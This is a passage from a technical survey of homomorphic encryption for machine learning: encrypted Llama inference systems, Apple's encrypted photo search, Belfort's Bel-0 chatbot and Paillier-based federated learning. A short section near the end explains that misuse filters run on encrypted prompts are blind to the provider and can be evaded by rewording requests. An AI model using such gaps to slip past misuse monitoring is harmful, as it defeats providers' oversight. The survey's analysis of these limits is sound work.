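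Recent systems for encrypted language models therefore generally leave the weights readable. *Cerium* (2025), which spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) both do this. Even with readable weights, generating one token with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, takes 544 seconds on an H100 GPU. Specialised hardware might eventually help. *FAME* (2025) presents an accelerator for multiplying two encrypted matrices, one of which can come from an outside model provider.

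A more realistic option is to protect only the weights that are secret. Many companies fine-tune a public model with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Encrypting those public weights would add a lot of computation without protecting anything secret. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) separates the public base model from the private matrices and protects both the matrices and the user's input. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* carries out the fine-tuning itself under encryption.

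### Copying a model through its answers

Encryption hides the stored weights, but anyone who can query the model can still try to train a copy on its answers, as with GAZELLE. Some attacks recover weights directly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the public interface to extract the final layer of two OpenAI language models (up to a change of coordinates) for less than $20.

Designers of encrypted systems usually exclude such attacks from their security claims. *Cerium* excludes them because the client has to receive the model's outputs. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) says that preventing extraction requires an additional mechanism, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what the outputs reveal.

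A common defence against model copying is to look for customers whose queries seem designed for it, but a server that cannot read the queries can only count them and set a limit. The provider can also reveal less in each answer, for example by returning only the most likely digit instead of all ten scores. The server can find the highest score under encryption, as the system of Kanpak and Unat does to choose each token, but this adds computation. In the design of Jiang and colleagues, the authority picks the highest score after decryption, so it could withhold the other nine from the data owner without extra computation.

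## Llama models run on encrypted prompts

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and predicts the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, running through all its layers again for each. Early fully homomorphic systems for transformers mostly stopped at prefill, or ran models such as BERT, which analyse text but do not generate it. One of these systems, THOR (2025), took 602 seconds on an A100 GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT-base. Fan and colleagues used THEMIS to run the far larger Llama 3 8B on a prompt of the same length, but THEMIS also covers only prefill.

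### One layer of THEMIS

Llama 3 8B represents each token by a list of 4,096 numbers and passes these lists through 32 layers. The client looks up the lists for its prompt and encrypts them. In each layer, the server then does the following:

1. It normalises each token's list by dividing it by the root of its mean square. Squaring and adding are easy, but the server needs a polynomial in place of 1/√x.
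2. It multiplies the lists by known weights to get queries, keys and values, and adjusts the queries and keys for each token's position.
3. It multiplies the encrypted queries by the encrypted keys, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the server multiplies these by the encrypted values.
4. It multiplies the result by another known matrix and adds it to the lists that entered the layer.
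5. It normalises again and multiplies by two known matrices, each of which widens the list to 14,336 numbers. It applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to one of the two results and multiplies it by the other, slot by slot. A third matrix narrows the product back to 4,096 numbers, and the server adds these to the lists from step 4.
6. It bootstraps the ciphertexts for the next layer.

Fan and colleagues first tried this with THOR's layout, which stores matrices by their diagonals, and then designed their own. They timed both on a layer in the middle of the model:

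| Stage | THOR layout | THEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Both normalisations | 0.22 s | 0.49 s |
| Queries, keys and values | 5.71 s | 1.09 s |
| Scores, softmax and multiplication by values | 11.70 s | 1.40 s |
| Matrix after attention | 5.42 s | 0.24 s |
| Three wide matrices and SiLU | 27.24 s | 4.32 s |
| Converting between layouts | 0.92 s | 1.27 s |
| Bootstrapping | 5.10 s | 2.30 s |
| Other | 4.56 s | 0.01 s |
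| Whole layer | 60.87 s | 11.12 s |

With the THOR layout, the server spent much of its time preparing unencrypted weights. Before it can multiply a ciphertext by weights, the server has to encode the weights as polynomials whose slots match those of the ciphertext. THOR assumes this is done in advance, which is reasonable for BERT. For Llama, the layout required 425,984 encoded polynomials per layer. At eight bytes per coefficient, each polynomial takes up at least half a megabyte, so a single layer would need more than 220 GB, but the server's H100 GPU has only 80 GB. The server therefore had to encode the weights during the computation, which took 28 of the 44 seconds it spent on matrix products.

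THEMIS arranges the activations so that several ciphertexts, each holding different tokens, can use the same encoded weights. In the first layer, this cut the time for preparing weights from 30.3 seconds to 1.1 seconds. The layout also lets softmax use the attention scores without rearranging them, and softmax's output is already arranged to be multiplied by the values. Multiplying queries by keys took 0.34 seconds instead of 9.88.

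Running all 32 layers took 1,651.9 seconds with the THOR layout and 366.4 seconds with THEMIS. The comparison is a little unfair to THOR because Fan and colleagues had to adapt it themselves to matrices much larger than those it was designed for.

### Why a few large values slow everything down

THEMIS replaces each nonlinear function with polynomials fitted to the range of inputs it receives in that layer. To find these ranges, Fan and colleagues ran the model on unencrypted sample texts, recorded the extremes and multiplied them by 1.2 for safety. The ranges from two collections of general English text were similar overall but differed at some positions in the network. An unusual input could therefore exceed a range without the server detecting it, as with the encrypted ReLU in ResNet-20.

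By the bound introduced earlier, the degree that suffices for a given error grows in proportion to the length of the range. A range ten times as long can therefore raise the degree from 63 to 630 and the number of levels from 6 to 10. It also roughly triples the number of ciphertext multiplications, which grows with the square root of the degree.

Llama models produce very large activations. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. They reduced these values with two techniques that other researchers had developed for ordinary language models. Neither technique requires retraining.

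The most extreme values occur when the model first processes certain special tokens, called attention sinks because later tokens attend heavily to them. Park and colleagues put such tokens in a fixed prefix before every prompt. The prefix is the same for all users and contains nothing secret, so the provider can compute its keys and values once, without encryption, and store them. This keeps the extreme values out of the ciphertexts. The prefix reduced the largest input to normalisation from 2,244 to 7.65, to SiLU from 23 to 10.8, and to softmax from 39.2 to 32.8.

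Other outliers always appear at the same few positions in a token's list. Rotating the list spreads them across more positions. This is a geometric rotation, not a cyclic shift of slots. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The sum of the squares is still 64, so the normalisation step divides by the same number as before. The provider builds the opposite rotation into the next weight matrix, so the model's output doesn't change. The provider can do all this in advance, so it adds no work under encryption.

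The two techniques work best together. The largest output of the last matrix in a layer fell from 310.6 to 12.1 with the prefix alone, to 14.9 with the rotation alone and to 1.9 with both.

Smaller values also help bootstrapping, which in CKKS works best on numbers between −1 and 1. Park and colleagues divide each slot by the largest value they expect in it, bootstrap, and then multiply by the same value. A number twice as large as expected loses two more bits of precision, which the model can usually tolerate. Exceeding a polynomial's range does much more damage, so they use wider safety margins for polynomial ranges.

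#### How much error the model tolerates

Researchers measure the effect of such errors by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. In simulations by Park and colleagues, errors of up to 2⁻¹² left the perplexity of Llama 3 8B at 6.13, while errors of 2⁻⁹ raised it to 6.33. Fan and colleagues started from the 2⁻¹² limit and tested which functions could tolerate larger errors. They allowed SiLU an error of 0.02, about 80 times that limit, which reduced the average degree of its polynomials from 64 to 23. SiLU was worth relaxing first because the server applies it to the widest lists in the model and saving levels there also speeds up the next matrix product.

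With either set of polynomials, perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. But Fan and colleagues measured this without encryption, on eight passages of 128 tokens. They report no perplexity for the encrypted model, only that it predicted the expected next token in all three runs of one test prompt. Their paper is therefore much better evidence of the system's speed than of the quality of its answers.

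### Softmax by repeated squaring

THEMIS and the system of Park and colleagues both compute softmax with an algorithm that Wonhee Cho and colleagues published in 2024. The server divides the scores by a power of two so that it only has to compute the exponential over a short interval. It then undoes this scaling by repeatedly squaring the results and dividing them by their sum.

For example, the softmax of the scores 0 and −4 is (0.982, 0.018). Dividing the scores by 4 gives 0 and −1, whose exponentials are 1 and 0.368. Squaring these gives 1 and 0.135, and dividing by their sum gives (0.881, 0.119), the softmax of 0 and −2. Squaring and dividing by the sum again gives (0.982, 0.018), the softmax of the original scores. Each round ends with proportions that add up to 1, so the numbers cannot keep growing.

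Like other encrypted systems, THEMIS first subtracts an estimate of the largest score. It uses a fixed value from the test runs. If the estimate is too low, a score can fall outside the interval where the exponential is accurate. If it is too high, the interval is wider than necessary and the server needs more rounds.

In THEMIS, most layers need two rounds, but the first two layers need four and the last needs five. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) also found that the last layer of Llama 3 8B is unusual. Across five datasets, its scores spanned up to 109, compared with less than 64 in the other 31 layers. The extra rounds in THEMIS need additional levels and bootstrapping, so timing a typical layer and multiplying by 32 can underestimate the total time.

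The algorithm also avoids bootstrapping most of the data. Squaring applies to all the scores but takes few levels. Dividing by the sum takes many levels because it requires a high-degree polynomial, but each row of scores has only one sum. The server can therefore collect the sums in a separate ciphertext and bootstrap only that.

### Encrypting only the end of a prompt

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the prompt length, so encrypting thousands of tokens is much harder than encrypting 128. Park and colleagues' system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, but the client encrypts only the last 128. The server processes the unencrypted tokens normally and stores their keys and values. It then processes the encrypted tokens, which attend to the unencrypted ones and each other.

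The secret part of the prompt has to come last because a token in a Llama model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Any activations after the secret part would depend on it and would have to be encrypted too. With this order, the readable tokens do not depend on anything encrypted, and most of attention consists of multiplying ciphertexts by numbers the server can read. Only the scores between two encrypted tokens require multiplying ciphertexts by each other.

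Each layer still has nearly 17 million encrypted scores, 4,096 for each of the 128 tokens in each of the 32 attention heads. They fill 256 ciphertexts of 65,536 slots, and bootstrapping all of these would take far too long. But there are only 4,096 row sums, which fit in one ciphertext. By carefully controlling the ranges, Park and colleagues compute softmax on the 256 ciphertexts in eight levels, compared with 13 in the original algorithm, and bootstrap only the sums.

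They also found a use for the empty slots in the ciphertext of sums. Dividing by the sums requires polynomials of degree 128. Any polynomial P of even degree with a positive leading coefficient can be written as

P(x) = U(x)² + V(x)² − m,

where U and V have at most half the degree and m is a constant. The server puts copies of x in the empty slots and evaluates U and V at the same time, in different slots. It then squares both, and adds them with one rotation. Splitting U and V in the same way, and repeating this twice more, would leave 16 polynomials of degree 8, just enough to fill the ciphertext. Factoring P into a product would also halve the degree, but the factors can be very large or very small, which CKKS handles badly.

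Park and colleagues estimate that prefill for Llama 2 7B takes 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. They timed only the second of the model's 32 layers, which took 2.66 seconds, and multiplied by 32. They compare this with an earlier system that took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, which are much more expensive.

Mixed prompts suit a user whose secret is short and whose context is not confidential. A clinician could leave a published treatment guideline readable and encrypt a question about a patient. The patient's full history would not fit into 128 tokens, or about 100 words. The readable part may also reveal the question's topic, even if the details stay hidden.

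### Producing the answer one token at a time

Park and colleagues estimate decoding at 33 seconds per token on the same eight cards. Prefill takes only 0.7 seconds per encrypted token because the server processes 128 of them together. Decoding handles one token at a time, which cannot fill the slots, just as a single image cannot in CryptoNets. Going from four cards to eight also shortens decoding by only 13%, compared with 41% for prefill. At these speeds, a 100-token answer would take 56 minutes.

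#### An encrypted cache that can grow

During decoding, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Ordinary language models therefore keep a key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them. When the prompt is encrypted, the cache consists of ciphertexts, and the server has to add each new token's keys and values in the right slots, but layouts such as THOR's assume a fixed number of tokens.

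Cachemir, by Yu, Soto and colleagues, interleaves the keys of several tokens in one ciphertext. Suppose a ciphertext has four slots and each key has two numbers. If the first token's key is (1, 2) and the second's is (3, 4), the ciphertext holds (1, 3, 2, 4). To compare both keys with the query (5, 6), the server arranges the query as (5, 5, 6, 6) and multiplies slot by slot, which gives (5, 15, 12, 24). It then rotates a copy of this result by two places and adds it to the original, which gives (17, 39, 17, 39). The first token's score is 17 and the second's is 39, and the server needed only one multiplication to compute both.

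This layout also makes adding a token easy. If only the first token has arrived, the ciphertext holds (1, 0, 2, 0). The server computes the second token's key in the form (0, 3, 0, 4) and adds the two ciphertexts. In Llama 3 8B, one ciphertext can hold the keys of eight tokens. The values need a different layout that spreads each token's numbers over many ciphertexts, but adding a token to them takes only multiplications by known numbers.

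Cachemir also fills empty ciphertext slots when it multiplies by the weight matrices. A token's 4,096 numbers take up an eighth of a ciphertext, so the server fills it with eight copies and multiplies them by eight diagonals of the matrix at once. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 512 multiplications instead of 4,096.

Yu, Soto and colleagues report that their system, Cachemir, runs Llama 3 8B on a GPU in less than 100 seconds per token. On CPUs, it was 67 times faster than THOR, which has no cache and so must reprocess the whole text for every token.

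#### Combining two encryption schemes

Yu, Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Cachemir, found that nonlinear functions took more than 70% of Cachemir's decoding time. Softmax over 1,024 scores needs 1,024 exponentials over a fairly narrow range, and CKKS can compute them together. It then needs the reciprocal of their sum, which can vary widely. CKKS needs many levels and several bootstrapping operations to approximate that reciprocal. TFHE can look it up in a table, but would be slow at computing 1,024 separate exponentials. In their test, softmax took 44.1 seconds entirely in CKKS, 57.9 seconds with both functions in TFHE, and 22.2 seconds with the exponentials in CKKS and the reciprocal in TFHE.

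An ordinary TFHE table is too coarse for a steep function such as 1/x. With four equal steps between 0.1 and 2, the table gives 2.96 at x = 0.22, where the true value is 4.55. ROSETTA uses narrower steps where the function is steep and stores a straight line for each step instead of a constant. With only two sections of four steps each, it gives 4.57 at the same point. The server computes every line and then uses the encrypted position of x to select the right result, so the choice stays hidden from the server.

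In simulations without encryption, ROSETTA raised perplexity by an average of 1.4% across four models, compared with 116% for an earlier method with ordinary tables. On Llama 3 8B, ROSETTA was about as accurate as Cachemir but faster. It took 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on an A100, depending on the length of the text, while Cachemir took 8.2 to 9.8 minutes.

These runtimes are several times longer than the 100 seconds in the Cachemir paper, probably partly because Yu, Ding and colleagues rewrote Cachemir in their own framework and added up the times of separate modules. Their results are useful for comparing the two methods, but they do not establish how long a user would wait.

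#### Choosing a token without seeing the scores

The model ends by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to continue is for the server to send the encrypted scores to the client, which decrypts them, chooses a token, encrypts that token's list of numbers and sends it back. The client has to stay online for the whole answer, but it exchanges far less data than in a protocol like GAZELLE. The client also sees all the scores, which makes the model easier to copy.

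Alternatively, the server can choose the token under encryption by repeating the squaring step from softmax. Another round turns (0.982, 0.018) into (0.9997, 0.0003), and further rounds bring the largest proportion as close to 1 as necessary. Close scores need more rounds. If the two leading proportions are 0.51 and 0.49, it takes eight to push the larger above 0.999. The server can then multiply the result by the table of token representations to get the encrypted list for the chosen token, which goes into the first layer.

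Users often want some randomness in the choice of token, which requires further steps. Park and colleagues leave token choice out of their system and refer to methods by two other groups, so their figure of 33 seconds per token does not include the time for that choice.

### How close this is to ordinary use

The published times cover different tasks on different hardware, so they show what each system can do rather than which is best:

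| System | Model and task | Hardware | Time | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base, 128 encrypted tokens | one A100 | 602 s | whole model |
| THOR layout, adapted by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, prefill, 128 encrypted tokens | one H100 | 1,651.9 s | all 32 layers, without the client's work |
| THEMIS | same | one H100 | 366.4 s | same |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, prefill, 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | one layer, multiplied by 32 |
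| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, one output token | eight RTX 4090s | 33 s | one layer, multiplied by 32, without token choice |
| Cachemir | Llama 3 8B, one output token | GPU | under 100 s | decoding, without prefill |
| ROSETTA | Llama 3 8B, one output token | one A100 | 5.2–6.8 min | sum of separately timed modules, without prefill |

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 systems that run language models of up to eight billion weights under CKKS without the client's help. Only four of them run a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of it, and also keep the entire prompt encrypted. The mixed prompts of Park and colleagues would not qualify, nor would *PowerSoftmax*, which replaces softmax with a form of attention that is easier to approximate but has to be part of the model during training.

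The survey found that close approximations of the original functions preserve high accuracy on practical tasks, for models from BERT-Tiny up to Llama 3 8B. The software that Al Badawi and colleagues released with it can so far run only BERT-Tiny and the slightly larger BERT-Mini under encryption. The Llama result is therefore probably evidence that the approximations are good enough, not a test of complete encrypted runs.

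Speed is a much bigger problem. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, so an answer that normally takes one second would take almost three hours. Most of the team works for Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption software, but they conclude in their survey that the method is still impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting for the answer.

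## Encrypted inference offered to the public: Apple's photo search and Belfort's chatbot

Since 2024, iPhones have used homomorphic encryption to recognise landmarks in their owners' photos. Apple keeps this fast by encrypting only one small step, a comparison with a database, and running the neural networks on the phone. In November 2026 Belfort, a start-up in Leuven and San Francisco, opened a public chatbot that runs all of Llama 3.1 8B on an encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer.

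### Apple's photo search

Enhanced Visual Search lets people find their photos of the Golden Gate Bridge by typing its name, even if the photos contain no location data. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the list of landmarks is too big to fit on a phone, so the phone has to ask a server. Apple divides the work as follows:

1. A neural network on the phone looks for a part of the photo that may show a landmark. The phone turns that part into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar images. It rounds each number to 8 bits and encrypts the list.
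2. Apple has divided its database into shards, each containing similar embeddings. The phone stores the centre of each shard, finds the one nearest to its own embedding, and sends that shard's number along with the ciphertext. The server can read the shard number.
3. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the entries in that shard. It returns the encrypted scores and the names of the candidate landmarks.
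4. The phone decrypts the scores. A small model on the phone then picks the best candidate, taking into account the phone's own location data and how popular each landmark is.

The comparison in the third step is a dot product. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the photo's is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplied by 127 and rounded, it becomes (76, 102). One landmark in the shard has the embedding (102, 76) and another has (127, 0). The photo's dot products with them are 15,504 and 9,652. Dividing by 127² gives 0.96 and 0.60, so the photo probably shows the first landmark.

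The server knows its own database, so it only has to multiply encrypted numbers by known ones and add the results. This requires neither bootstrapping nor a polynomial to replace an activation function. Apple uses the BFV scheme, which suits embeddings rounded to whole numbers. In 2024 Apple described its parameters as giving 128-bit security even against quantum computers, but that was two years before the new quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE.

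The server can read the shard number and learn roughly what the photo shows, so Apple tries to hide whose photo it is. Each request passes through a relay, run by another company, that removes the phone's network address. The phone also sends fake queries among the real ones. Apple states the resulting protection as differential privacy with ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each user's photo library. Roughly, any pattern of queries the server sees is at most e^0.8, or 2.2, times as likely with one library as with another, apart from an added probability of one in a million. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a user had photographed the Eiffel Tower could become at most about 69% sure either way.

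The fake queries save a lot of computation. Gentry said a server normally must process every record, but Apple's server can skip the other shards because the relay and the fake queries obscure what this reveals. In *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024), the paper behind the protocol, the server learns only a noisy count of the overall traffic. The method works best when many people search at once. The paper reports eight million queries in 117 minutes, or about 1,100 per second, roughly 10,000 times faster than earlier private search systems.

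#### The complaint about consent

Apple switched the feature on by default. Jeff Johnson, a Mac software developer, came across the new setting on his iPhone in December 2024, according to a passage quoted in *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (Tsai, 2025). His blog post about it became the most popular item of the day on the technology forum Hacker News.

Jeremy Kun, a Google engineer who works on homomorphic encryption, collected the reactions in *FHE and the public*. Johnson did not dispute the cryptography but argued that any software can have bugs, so data is certain to stay private only if it never leaves the device. He had also never wanted to search his photos for landmarks, so even a tiny risk was not worth it to him. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who could have assessed the system, complained that Apple had turned it on while he was on holiday. Evan Boehs, another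 blogger, worked through the protocol and decided to leave the feature on, but thought Apple should have asked first.

On its support page, Apple explains how to turn the feature off and says it does not store requests after returning the results or link them to an account. It does not explain why it didn't ask for permission. Two of the feature's developers gave a talk about it at a cryptography conference in March 2025, but Kun notes that they did not address the complaint either. Boehs already trusted the system and wanted Apple to ask, so stronger encryption would not have resolved the complaint.

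### Four small models from Google

Converting a program to run efficiently under HE normally takes a team of cryptographers, as Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, points out. Google is developing HEIR, an open-source compiler, to automate the work. It takes a network that someone has already trained and produces a program that runs it on encrypted inputs. In August 2026 Google released four examples, which it had prepared with several partners, including Belfort. In a more candid companion article, Kun (2026) gives their running times on a single processor thread:

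| Model | Use | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | detecting credit card fraud | 2 seconds |
| Group of small networks | finding unusual network traffic | 30 seconds |
| Recommendation model adapted for HE | choosing content for a user | 5 minutes |
| Ten-layer convolutional network | recognising the phrase that wakes a voice assistant | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector has layers of 128, 64 and 2 neurons. Its input fits in one CKKS ciphertext, and it needs no bootstrapping. Even so, it takes about 4,000 times as long as the unencrypted version, which runs in half a millisecond. The other three models are slower still and need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. According to colleagues of Kun's, the recommendation model takes about half a second on a GPU. That is 50 times as long as the unencrypted version takes on an ordinary processor.

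HEIR still requires the user to specify the range of inputs that each activation function will receive, a guess that Lee, Kang and colleagues also had to make for ResNet-20.

#### Where Kun expects it to be useful

Kun looks for tasks that a small model can do well. Some Google engineers have found that transformers bring no benefit in their fields, so their models have changed little since about 2020. HE also makes most sense when the user's data is sensitive and the company wants to keep its model secret. If only the user's data is sensitive, the simplest solution is to run the model on the user's device, as Google Maps has done with location history since late 2024.

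Storing evaluation keys is a problem for a service with many users. The largest HEIR examples need about 40 GiB of keys per user, so the keys for a million users would fill more than 2,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Kun's estimate of 512 drives is too low. Kun also calculates that moving one user's keys from disk to a GPU would take hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the encrypted computation itself. Most of the key material is for bootstrapping, which helps explain how Apple can offer its search to so many people.

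Kun suggests that a manufacturer could use HE to diagnose faults in a customer's factory machine without learning how much the factory produces. Such a service would not have to handle millions of factories or return a diagnosis immediately. Two companies could also use HE to compute a joint business report. One practitioner told Kun that nobody would care if a monthly report took a week to run.

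### Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot

In the same article, Kun wrote that encrypted language models were still very far from practical, with even the best systems taking seconds per token. Belfort released its chatbot, Bel-0, three and a half months later. In the company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, Laurens De Poorter (2026) reports that the chatbot runs on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second. At that rate, a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Park and colleagues' system would need almost an hour, but it runs on consumer graphics cards, which are much cheaper than B200s.

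A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The encrypted key-value cache grows with every token and has to stay in GPU memory. To allow longer texts, Belfort would have to spread the prompt and cache over several ciphertexts, adapt the attention step to work across them, and adjust the precision of the encrypted calculations. The length limits also prevent users from asking follow-up questions, because the server would have to process the earlier exchange again as part of the prompt. The whole system serves only one request at a time.

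De Poorter recommends Bel-0 for summarising or classifying documents. With prompts this short, the document could be no longer than a paragraph.

Bel-0 sends far less data than protocols such as GAZELLE. A request takes about 0.5 MB, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt, and a streamed answer of 100 tokens brings the total to 1.4 MB. The answer takes only about 9 kB per token, so the client probably doesn't have to encrypt each token and send it back before the server can compute the next. Every earlier system that Kun knew of needed this round trip.

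Bel-0 does not meet Kun's condition that both sides should have something to protect. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer. A user who ran it locally would get faster answers and keep the prompt entirely private. Belfort presents Bel-0 as proof that encrypted language models work, and plans successors with 27 and 70 billion weights. Encryption would be more useful for models of that size, which few customers can run themselves, or for models whose owners keep the weights secret.

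#### How far it is the first

De Poorter's description of Bel-0 as "the first large language model that runs entirely on encrypted data" is too broad. De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) had already run GPT-2 under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) on GPUs in *EncryptedLLM*. Kanpak and Unat's system generated text with GPT-2 small and chose each token under encryption. Cachemir ran decoding for Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as Belfort's model. Cornami (2025) and the start-up DESILO also announced the deployment of a language model under FHE in September 2025, before Belfort announced its product.

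Belfort's claim about speed is better supported. Its chief technology officer, Michiel Van Beirendonck, says that Bel-0 is the first to exceed one token per second, while the fastest research system described earlier took 33 seconds per token. De Poorter's claim that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes is therefore plausible, though some of the gain comes from the hardware. Bel-0 is also unusual in that anyone with a web browser can try it. Belfort says that Bel-0 builds on known techniques.

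#### One key for everybody

De Poorter also writes that only the user has the key to the answer, which would hide it from both Belfort and the company that runs the servers, but this is untrue of the public preview. All users of the preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, the starting number from which its software generates that key. Belfort acknowledges that anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it, and Belfort itself receives all of them.

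The preview therefore gives users no cryptographic protection against Belfort, and they have to trust the company not to read their messages, as they would with an ordinary chatbot. The announcement warns people to use only test data but doesn't mention the shared key. On the chat page, Belfort invites visitors to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests sensitive questions about lab results and clients' portfolios, but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

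The shared key saves storage and setup time. The server needs a separate set of evaluation keys for each secret key, and each set takes up about 45 GB and takes an hour to upload at 100 megabits per second. Belfort says that testers have already run the system with their own keys, and that later releases will generate a separate key on each customer's device. De Poorter's claim describes the version of Bel-0 with separate keys.

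### What individual keys leave exposed

Even with individual keys, the server sees when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it comes from. It may also learn the length of the answer. The server cannot read the token that marks the end of an answer, so either it generates tokens up to the length limit every time or the client has to signal when to stop.

Apple hides similar traces with its relay and fake queries. Belfort could easily add a relay, but each fake query would occupy eight B200s for as long as a real question. On Apple's server, a fake query only requires some extra dot products.

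Users also have to trust the software that encrypts their prompts, since it sees the text and holds the key. Johnson's argument about bugs applies to this software too. With a chatbot on a web page, the provider sends the software each time the user opens the page, and could send a particular customer a version that leaks their prompts. A separate program inspected by outside experts would reduce this risk.

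Like the research systems, Bel-0 does not prove that the server ran the right model. Belfort replies that ordinary AI services don't either. Customers can still test the service by occasionally asking questions whose correct answers they already know. The server cannot read the questions, so it cannot recognise the tests and treat them differently. But such tests would probably miss a server that used the wrong model only now and then.

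### Enforcing rules without reading prompts

Ordinary chatbot providers can scan conversations for misuse and suspend accounts, but a provider that cannot read the prompts has to rely on other methods. The simplest is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. The model produces refusals with the same weights as its other answers, so they still work under encryption.

The provider could also run a second network on the encrypted prompt to detect misuse, much as Google's example detects fraud in encrypted payments. But that network's result would also be encrypted, and only the user could decrypt it. Kun discusses the same problem for fingerprint checks, where the server needs the match result before it can let someone in. A user who decrypts the result and reports it can lie. To prevent this, the user's device could add a zero-knowledge proof that it decrypted the result correctly, without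 revealing the key. Kun has heard that this is possible but still hard to scale to schemes such as CKKS, and it would add to the delay.

The server can also act on the verdict without learning it. If the second network outputs 1 for an acceptable prompt and 0 for a forbidden one, the server can multiply the encrypted answer by this output, so a user who sends a forbidden prompt gets only zeros. The provider would not know that it had blocked anything. It could not suspend a persistent offender or notice that the network was rejecting harmless questions, and a user could keep rewording a forbidden request until one version got through.

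This matters little for Bel-0, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and use it without supervision. It would be a serious problem for a company that wanted to offer a much more capable model under encryption and relied on monitoring to prevent misuse.

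## Paillier in federated learning: adding up encrypted gradients

Several hospitals or banks can train a network together without pooling their records. Each computes corrections to the weights from its own data, and a server adds the corrections up. The server only has to add, so it can use Paillier's scheme, which became the most popular choice for this task.

### Paillier's scheme

To make a key, the key holder picks two large primes, p and q, and computes n = pq and λ, the smallest number that both p − 1 and q − 1 divide. The public key is n and a number g, usually n + 1. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r that has no factor in common with n and computes

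c = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n².

The private key is λ and a number μ. With g = n + 1, μ is the number for which λμ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by n. Decryption is

m = L(c^λ mod n²) · μ mod n, where L(u) = (u − 1)/n.

This works because (1 + n)ᵐ expands to 1 + mn plus multiples of n², which vanish modulo n². Raising the ciphertext to the power λ turns rⁿ into 1, whatever r was, and turns 1 + mn into 1 + λmn. L then extracts λm, and multiplying by μ cancels the λ.

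With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77, n² is 5,929, g is 78, λ is 30 and μ is 18. To encrypt 3 with r = 2, the sender computes 78³ × 2⁷⁷ modulo 5,929, which is 232 × 3,791, or 2,020. Encrypting 5 with r = 3 gives 386 × 3,155, or 2,385. The server multiplies the two ciphertexts modulo 5,929 and gets 3,352. The key holder raises this to the power λ, again modulo 5,929, and gets 694. Then (694 − 1)/77 is 9, and multiplying by μ gives 162, which is 8 modulo 77, the sum of 3 and 5.

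Multiplying ciphertexts adds the messages because the messages are exponents:

(gᵃ · rⁿ) × (gᵇ · sⁿ) = gᵃ⁺ᵇ · (rs)ⁿ.

The result is an ordinary encryption of a + b with the random number rs. No noise builds up, so the server can add any number of values as long as their total stays below n. It can also multiply an encrypted message by a known number k by raising the ciphertext to the power k, which is how the early inference protocols computed their weighted sums. But nobody knows how to multiply two encrypted messages without the private key.

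Anyone who can factor n can compute λ and decrypt everything encrypted under that key. A large enough quantum computer could factor n with Shor's algorithm, so someone who records Paillier ciphertexts today could decrypt them once such a machine exists.

### What gradients give away

In federated learning, each client keeps its data and trains its own copy of the network on it. Clients can be phones, but in the systems below they are usually organisations. Each client sends the server its new weights or its gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the network's error would rise if that weight rose slightly. The server adds these up and returns the total, which every client uses to update its copy before the next round.

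The records never leave the client, but the gradient it sends can reveal them. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 5, and the error rises by 0.2 for each unit added to the neuron's sum. The gradient is then 0.6 for the first weight, 1.0 for the second and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the client's inputs, 3 and 5.

Real updates combine many examples, so simple division is no longer enough. A common attack starts from a random guess at the data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the real one. DAGER, an attack on language models, checks every token in the vocabulary to see which ones fit the gradient, which combines the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. In *SHE-LoRA*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested DAGER on unprotected updates from a language model with three billion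 weights. With four film-review sentences per update, it scored 95 out of 100 on a measure of matching words, but the score fell to 61 with eight sentences and 10 with sixteen. On a second set of reviews, it scored 38 even with four.

Repeated rounds give an attacker more information about a client's training data. *HE-OFT* cites an attack that tests whether a particular record was in that data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 25.3% of the records when it combined the client's updates from every round, and 0.18% when it used only one snapshot.

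### One key for all the clients

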